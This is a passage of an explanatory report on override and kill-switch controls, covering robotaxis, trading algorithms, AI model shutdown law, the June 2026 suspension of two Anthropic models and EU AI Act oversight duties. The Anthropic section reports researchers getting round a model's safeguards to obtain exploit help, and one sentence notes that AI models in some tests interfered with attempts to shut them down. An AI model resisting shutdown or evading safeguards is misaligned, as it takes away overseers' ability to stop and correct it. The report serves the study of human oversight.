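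The consortium's director, quoted by ANSI (2020), compared these functions to the stop and call buttons in an elevator. The comparison fits the stop button less well, because a car that stops in a freeway lane may be in more danger than before, while a stopped elevator has nothing coming up behind it. Safe Autonomy (2022), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, raises the problem of a drunk passenger or an eight-year-old travelling alone. Requiring someone in the car to be fit to drive would solve this problem, but it would also exclude many of the people whom driverless cars could help most.

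A controlled stop reduces the harm of a mistaken press, because the ADS can brake gently and look for a safe place to stop. But the button then depends on the ADS, which may be unable to carry out the request if its software has frozen or can no longer track the road. Most passenger buttons probably lack a second route like the one the manual switch had at Salem. A sensible compromise would be a button that normally signals the ADS to stop, backed by a separate, simpler circuit that slows the car if the ADS does not respond within a second or two. NHTSA could test this by disabling the main computer and pressing the button.

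### The Cybercab and the Zoox exemption

On 3 September 2026, before the new rules were in place, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal standard.

NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. Its opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 cars and describes them as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". The agency wants to see the technical data behind the certification and to know how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards did not apply to the car. NHTSA said publicly that the existing standards would remain in force until it finished changing them.

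The public still does not know Tesla's reasoning. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that the company had answered NHTSA's 21 questions but that the public version contained no information. Tesla might argue that a rule about a driver's foot cannot apply to a car that has no driver. That reading has some appeal, since the 1995 rule was plainly not written with such cars in mind. But NHTSA rejected a similar reading in a 2016 letter to Google, where it accepted that software could count as the driver but said it would have to change the brake standard to allow a car without the foot control. The June proposal would also be largely unnecessary if the pedal rule already exempted these cars.

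The investigation mostly concerns whether Tesla broke the rule, which is a separate question from whether the Cybercab drives safely. IT之家 reports that Tesla has meanwhile expanded the service, starting Cybercab rides in Dallas in November, with plans to start them in Miami on 10 December.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, makes a small vehicle with seats that face each other and no manual controls. It too began by certifying its own vehicle, in 2022, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 the agency closed that investigation and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, the exemption covered all of the company's purpose-built vehicles on US public roads. NHTSA approved Zoox's petition for a broader exemption in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

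Under the general exemption law, a company must show that an exemption serves the public interest and, on the grounds most relevant to a robotaxi, that the car will be about as safe as one that meets the standards. The law usually limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year. The estimated 1,000 Cybercabs would fall within that limit, so Tesla's choice not to apply probably had more to do with time, or with plans for a much larger fleet. Zoox's route was slower, but NHTSA had to judge the car before the company could expand. The agency is still examining Tesla's grounds for the Cybercab while passengers ride in it. If Tesla suffers no real penalty, other companies will have little reason to apply for exemptions.

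### Treaty and UN rules

Many other countries first had to deal with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which the US has not joined. The treaty requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepted automated systems if they met UN vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off.

Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the requirement for a human driver as satisfied while an automated driving system is driving, provided that the system complies with the applicable technical regulations and the country's own law on how such vehicles may operate. The exception applies only within that country, so being legal in Germany does not give a driverless car the right to enter a neighbouring state. The article therefore leaves it to technical regulations and national law whether a car must have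 a steering wheel and pedals.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, still requires a driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car, unless the situation is urgent. Ten seconds is well above the median times in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, though below the slowest. The figure is less critical than Boeing's four seconds because the car stops even if the driver never responds.

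The regulation also limits the driver's power to override. A light touch on the wheel must not switch the system off, and the system may weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision. These limits are a sensible way to reduce mistaken overrides, but they depend heavily on the sensors. If the system mistook a shadow for a truck, it could block a correct swerve.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has since drafted broader rules for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles with no driver. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a structured argument that its vehicle is safe, let inspectors audit how it manages safety, pass tests, and keep reporting on the vehicle's performance. This looks like a better replacement for the driver than a stopping-distance test alone, but the manufacturer writes much of the evidence, so inspectors need enough expertise to challenge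 it.

### What Waymo's crash data measure

The best evidence about cars with nobody in the driver's seat comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), an article in Fortune, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers.

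Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result, did the analysis and chose the comparison. Robotaxis are also hard to compare with ordinary drivers because they drive in different places and at different times. But even if the true human rate were only half Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo drove those miles in cars that still had steering wheels and brake pedals, mostly Jaguar I-Pace SUVs. The data are therefore much stronger evidence about removing the driver than about removing the controls. The controls make little difference in the seconds before a crash, because a passenger in the back seat cannot reach the brake pedal. They matter more after a car gets stuck, when a police officer or one of Waymo's roadside staff can climb in and drive it away. Neither the Cybercab nor the Zoox vehicle has a comparable record.

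The figure also covers cars supported by remote staff, so it doesn't measure how the ADS would have done alone. And because Waymo's figure counts only crashes, it would leave out a patient's death if a robotaxi contributed to it by delaying an ambulance. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, quoted by the transport unions, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

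### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Much of the remaining human judgement now comes from remote staff. Waymo's remote staff do not normally steer. When the ADS cannot resolve something, such as whether a lane is closed, it sends them a question with the car's camera images. A staff member answers or suggests a route, but the ADS still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. The car slows or waits, which gives the staff member time to think and avoids the worst problem the Tempe driver faced. But this helps only when the ADS detects that it needs help. Uber's software in Tempe would probably not have detected that until it was too late.

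The arrangement also assumes that the cars will not all request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and these requests surged. Answers took longer, cars waited at junctions, and traffic backed up around them until Waymo suspended the service.

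Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute, and nobody waits. During a power cut they send 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes for an answer, even though every staff member is still working at full speed and making good decisions.

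In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. That may be plenty when cars run into problems separately, but far too few when one problem affects many cars at once. Ordinary cars with a second driver don't have this weakness, because each has its own. Limiting the number of cars per staff member would help a little, but keeping enough staff for the worst hour of the year would be very expensive.

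Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early operations. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably the right remedy, but it removed some human checks that may have prevented crashes. Waymo removed them because they had caused a traffic jam, which is much easier to see than a crash that didn't happen. It could find out whether the checks had prevented crashes by reviewing past requests and counting how often staff had told a car not to go.

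### Police access and fleet suspensions

Emergency workers need to keep driverless cars out of dangerous places and to move any that have already stopped there. AAMVA (2026), which represents state vehicle and police administrators, asked NHTSA to keep manual brakes partly for these workers. A brake pedal would not help them keep a car away, because a firefighter in the street cannot reach it while the car is approaching. It could help them move a stopped car, but only together with a wheel or some other means of steering.

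A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. That is quick enough for a building fire that will last all night but too slow for an officer who has just stepped into the road, so the car still has to recognise a raised hand.

Manufacturers could give emergency workers a plug-in controller that moves the car at walking pace. It would do most of what they need a steering wheel for, and passengers could not misuse it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) wants anyone who drives a car remotely to hold a proper licence. That seems reasonable for staff who steer, but less relevant for those who only respond to a car's requests for guidance.

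The company and the regulator now hold the most powerful override over a robotaxi, because they can stop a whole fleet. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

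A fleet suspension suits this kind of fault because every car runs much the same software. A mistake by one car is likely to recur in others, and a human driver could correct only the car they were in. But a suspension can't protect the first victim, and regulators can be slow to order one. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by General Motors' Cruise subsidiary hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misclassified the collision, and then tried to pull over as its fallback mode required, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of failing to show officials the full video at first.

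Suspensions can also do harm, because passengers who switch to ordinary taxis take on more risk if Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as its data suggest. That argument is weaker for freeways, since Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025 and most of its record comes from city streets. California's decision to ban the cars only from the roads where they had failed therefore seems reasonable, and is better than suspending the whole service. Deciding when to lift the ban will be harder, because the absence of collisions so far is weak evidence of how the cars will behave at the next closed lane.

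## Kill switches for trading algorithms and AI models

A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, so financial regulators require fast stop controls, which traders call kill switches. These work far faster than the suspension of a robotaxi fleet, which can take regulators weeks, as it did when California suspended Cruise. Lawmakers have tried to impose a similar duty on AI developers, so far with little success.

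### What the trading rules require

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to buy or sell, how much and at what price, with little or no human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) contains the main EU rules for firms that trade this way. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders (offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet) on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel only the orders from a faulty program.

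The article does not mention a button. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, responds to a question about whether one button had to cancel everything. It describes the duty as the ability to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and it helps little if the faulty program keeps sending new orders. The regulation therefore also requires automatic checks before an order leaves the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have their own kill switch, for use when, for example, a firm is technically unable to delete its orders. Like the extra coil in the breakers at Salem, the exchange's switch is a second route that can work when the firm's own computers have failed.

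The US rule focuses on stopping bad orders before they reach the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. These checks must be automatic and run before the trade, as the legal news site JD Supra explained.

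EU rules require firms to assess themselves every year and stress-test their systems. US rules require brokers to review their controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify that the controls comply. Knight Capital, a large American broker, had carried out reviews, and its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before its trading program went wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

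Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of old software it had stopped using but never deleted. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding new code to it for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started that day. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

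When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending new orders for customer orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own.

Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen had no alarms,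 did not show the account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology team then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when they cut back the cooling. Both steps would have made sense if the diagnoses behind them had been right.

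Disconnecting the program would have required much less understanding than repairing it, because staff only had to know that its orders were wrong. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Without one, a technician would probably hesitate to cut off a program that handled about one percent of US share trading, especially if a repair seemed close.

Knight had missed all of this in its reviews. In the first, it mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was unintentional. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

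### Why a fast system needs automatic limits

Knight's unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion. At that rate, an operator who took one minute to notice the problem, decide what to do and act would have left Knight with about $150 million of unwanted positions. An automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds.

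The faster a system runs, the more harm it can do before a person reacts, but a limit on the amount at risk caps the harm at any speed. If Knight's program had traded ten times as fast, the firm would have held $1.5 billion of unwanted positions by the time the same operator stopped it, while the automatic limit would still have halted trading at around $100 million.

Knight already had part of such a system. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, and the faulty program, at its average rate, would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Another Knight trading group had automatic shutdowns that halted certain strategies once they lost too much.

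### The $444 billion order at Citigroup

Citigroup's London trading business had more automatic limits, and they stopped most of a much larger error. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

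The trader checked the value, but a price feed was unavailable and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator that oversees the soundness of large financial firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the other 646, which were soft blocks, with one click and without scrolling down. A final window showed that the rest of the basket was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

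| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | About $25 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

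The soft blocks let the trader overrule the machine, and the trader was wrong to do so, but the poor warnings were also to blame. The most useful one should have stated the value of the whole basket, but because price data was missing, it read "Wave notional cannot be found". Most of the others concerned individual shares, so the trader would have had to read many lines to learn one important fact. A system that cannot work out the size of an order should refuse to send it, since a missing number gives the trader no reason to stop.

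Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013. London had no such limit, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. Other limits were too loose to help much. The bank suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived, but it had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. A limit set that high can stop serving a purpose even though the software works. After the incident, Citigroup restored the 5 percent threshold and added a $4 billion limit for baskets in London.

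The staff who monitored for such errors did not stop this one. The team that usually monitored the bank's own orders was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. They telephoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

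The trader noticed the problem first, because a risk screen showed a large negative position where there should have been a positive one. Cancelling the order took about three more minutes and several attempts. Human intervention helped at Citigroup partly because the algorithm had split the sale into small pieces to spread over the day. The person who stopped it also knew what the order was supposed to be, which nobody at Knight could easily work out.

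Automatic limits can also stop trading unnecessarily. Citigroup loosened its price limit because a volatile market would have triggered it too often, and a needless stop can leave a bank exposed if it interrupts a trade meant to offset another risk. A reasonable arrangement is to let software pause trading at a fairly low limit and have a person decide whether to restart it. The person can then find out what is wrong without new trades adding to the losses. The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticized the bank for testing each system separately, which could not show what would happen when a bad order passed from one system to the next.

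### Shutdown duties for AI models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. It mainly covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, the developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled.

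The bill also sensibly required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Knight's staff lacked the first kind of instruction. According to a California Assembly analysis, operators of large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model. But the bill did not define "promptly", so it would have been hard to tell whether a shutdown that took six hours complied.

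Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, though they may include a shutdown plan in their frameworks.

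Montana also dropped a shutdown duty before enacting Senate Bill 212 of 2025, the Right to Compute Act, which covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted text requires a risk management policy instead. That policy could include manual control, but an operator could write a thorough one and still have nobody able to run the facility by hand.

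An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releasing their most advanced models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Ten days later, the government used export law to force two models off the market.

### How two AI models went offline in June 2026

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

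On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including those in the United States and its own employees, access to either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never used export controls to remove a commercial AI product from the market.

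The US government's letter ordering the suspension of access arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the model Fable a short message about once a minute. It stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived, according to Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

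That is one user's experience, and Anthropic may have spent much of the time reading the letter and deciding how to comply. It disagreed with the order and saw no emergency, and it might act much faster if it saw one. Even so, the delay includes the time people need to decide, which a test of the switch alone would leave out, and Knight's losses took less than an hour.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected US organizations on 26 June. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Access through the large cloud platforms took longer.

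The government never published its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could produce the demonstration.

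If that is right, this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and switching off both models for everyone looks like a wrong activation. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have had information it did not share. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. It also noted that a licence requirement covering every foreign person in every country was unprecedented.

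Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. This suggests a narrower response was possible, although Anthropic needed time to build it. The company itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that private, one-off orders leave the industry and the public unsure what the threat is.

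### What a shutdown cannot reach

Anthropic could withdraw the two models because they ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the developer's kill switch has no effect on those copies.

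A developer can't shut down copies of its model that other people run from published weights, so SB 1047's shutdown duty would have covered only the models and derivatives that the developer controls. A duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of large models. But the narrower duty would have covered the models that are easiest to stop. For published models, the decision to release the weights matters more than any later shutdown, because nobody can reverse the release.

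A shutdown also leaves competing models running. One of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and an order to Anthropic could not affect it. A shutdown also doesn't remove what a model has already produced, such as attack code saved on someone's computer or a program it started on another server. Similarly, the trading kill switch cancels open orders but leaves completed trades in place.

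In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a good reason to put the switch where the model cannot alter it. The results of testing an emergency stop on a model that does not resist shutdown may not apply to one that does.

### What a shutdown costs the users

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the June order. The company relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", though a plaintiff seeking an urgent court order has reason to use strong language. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while evaluating them. The shutdown therefore interrupted some safety testing that might have shown whether it was necessary.

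Anthropic's older models remained available, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback probably kept many users from losing service completely. It would help less if the fault affected every model from the same company, or if a customer's software worked properly only with the newest one.

Stopping a model will probably do more harm as hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend on it, which raises h, the harm of a wrong activation, in the value formula. People may then hesitate to use the switch even when they should, and a control that works perfectly could become vestigial because nobody dares to use it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes another government shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has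 a financial reason to argue against switching off its own product.

More selective controls would disrupt fewer users. EU trading firms must be able to trace each order to a client and an algorithm, so they can stop one client or algorithm without stopping the others. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. If AI companies verified the identity of customers who used the most dangerous capabilities, they could suspend a smaller group, though customers would lose some privacy.

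AI companies need automatic limits for the same reason that trading firms do. Fable already had filters that blocked a suspicious request and passed it to a less capable model. These filters act within seconds, long before anyone could decide on a full shutdown. But a trading firm can set its limit in dollars, and AI developers have no comparable measure of danger. Filters have to classify requests by their meaning, so they more often block harmless requests and allow dangerous ones.

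Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would consider how much new ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Companies and regulators could agree before an emergency which score would justify a full shutdown. The companies that write the scale would also be subject to it, so the government should test the scoring independently.

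Developers should also practise shutting models off. A company could withdraw one model from a small share of consenting customers without telling them the exact time, then measure how long the cutoff took and how many customers' services kept working on the fallback. This would inconvenience some people but do far less harm than learning during a real emergency that a hospital's software has no fallback.

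## The EU AI Act's human oversight clause

California dropped its proposed shutdown duty for AI models, but the European Union has enacted a broader requirement for override controls. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them, overrule their output and stop them. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If an employer buys a tool for ranking job applicants from the software company that developed it, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

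### What an overseer must be able to do

In July 2026, a law amended much of the Act but not the wording of Article 14, according to *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text from the European Commission.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements the rules on accuracy, data quality and risk management. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

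Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

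A safe state is easy to define for a hiring tool, because recruiters can read the applications themselves. But if an agency halts software that pays welfare benefits, claimants may go without money, so a safe halt has to include another way of paying them.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4 percent, but if the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement would be disproportionate. The waiver can therefore remove the second check in fields where a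 false match can lead to arrest or detention.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous, they must suspend it and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and people have a right to know when such a system helps make decisions about them.

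The Act does not limit how many cases an overseer can handle in a day, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could therefore buy a well-designed tool and give its recruiters too little time to check anything.

### Which systems and from what date

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use, or because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

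The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
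| Machinery | Equivalent rules under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Type-approved cars and aircraft | Only through the rules for those industries |
| Systems already on the market when the duties begin | Only after a significant design change, but by 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |

The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their existing approval systems. When the Commission writes detailed rules under those systems, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account", which gives it room to depart from them. Article 14 therefore does not by itself require a steering wheel in a robotaxi or a second pilot in an airliner. The Omnibus treats machinery similarly. It also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws already give equal protection, so that the Commission can limit some of the AI Act's duties there. Those could include the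 oversight duties for medical devices.

Under the exemption for existing systems, a provider that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. A significant design change ends the exemption, so a provider might put off redesigning a poor override screen to keep the whole product exempt.

### The draft technical standard

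Article 14 does not say how to measure whether oversight is effective, so much depends on the technical standard that will accompany it. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects of the Act's technical standards.

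*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the European draft on oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, say they can skip the usual final vote on AI standards if this consultation goes well, and deal with comments in the next version. That saves time, but a weakness that commenters point out could remain in the first edition.

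The draft covers several things that Article 14 leaves out. DIN lists clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. Another clause covers the independence of the people who check biometric matches, which the invented example above suggests is essential. The clause on reaction time could prevent a provider from repeating Boeing's mistake with the 737 MAX, but only if it requires reaction times to be measured in realistic conditions.

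### A hiring tool that recruiters almost never overrule

Suppose an employer uses a tool that recommends which applicants to interview. Recruiters have to approve each recommendation and can reject it with one click. In a typical month the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, and the recruiters reject four.

The tool is almost certainly high-risk. A provider can classify some Annex III systems as not high-risk, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling.

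Rejecting four recommendations in 1,000 does not by itself break the law, because Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a system but sets no minimum for how often they do so. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool is wrong. To estimate that, experienced recruiters who have not seen the tool's output could assess the same 1,000 applications. If they find five bad recommendations, the employer's recruiters may have caught nearly all of them, and the override is a dormant control. If they find 80, the employer's recruiters missed at least 76, and the override is close to vestigial.

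In the second case, the provider would have trouble showing that it complied if it had never tested whether recruiters could spot bad recommendations, even though the button works and the manual mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the provider's warnings make overseers more aware of their bias.

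The employer may also be at fault. If a recruiter has to check 500 recommendations in a seven-hour day, each one gets about 50 seconds. If managers demand a written explanation every time a recruiter rejects a recommendation but never when one is approved, recruiters will soon learn to approve. Either practice would be good evidence that the employer had not given recruiters the authority and support that Article 26 requires.

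So a working but unused override probably complies if it is dormant but not if it is vestigial. Proving which it is will be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows automation bias and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew and how quickly they approved each case.

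Hiring also has no agreed right answer. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats its tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's and the tool fails. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might still judge the process fair. EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics and more on context, so a recruiter who follows the provider's threshold could still overlook unlawful discrimination.

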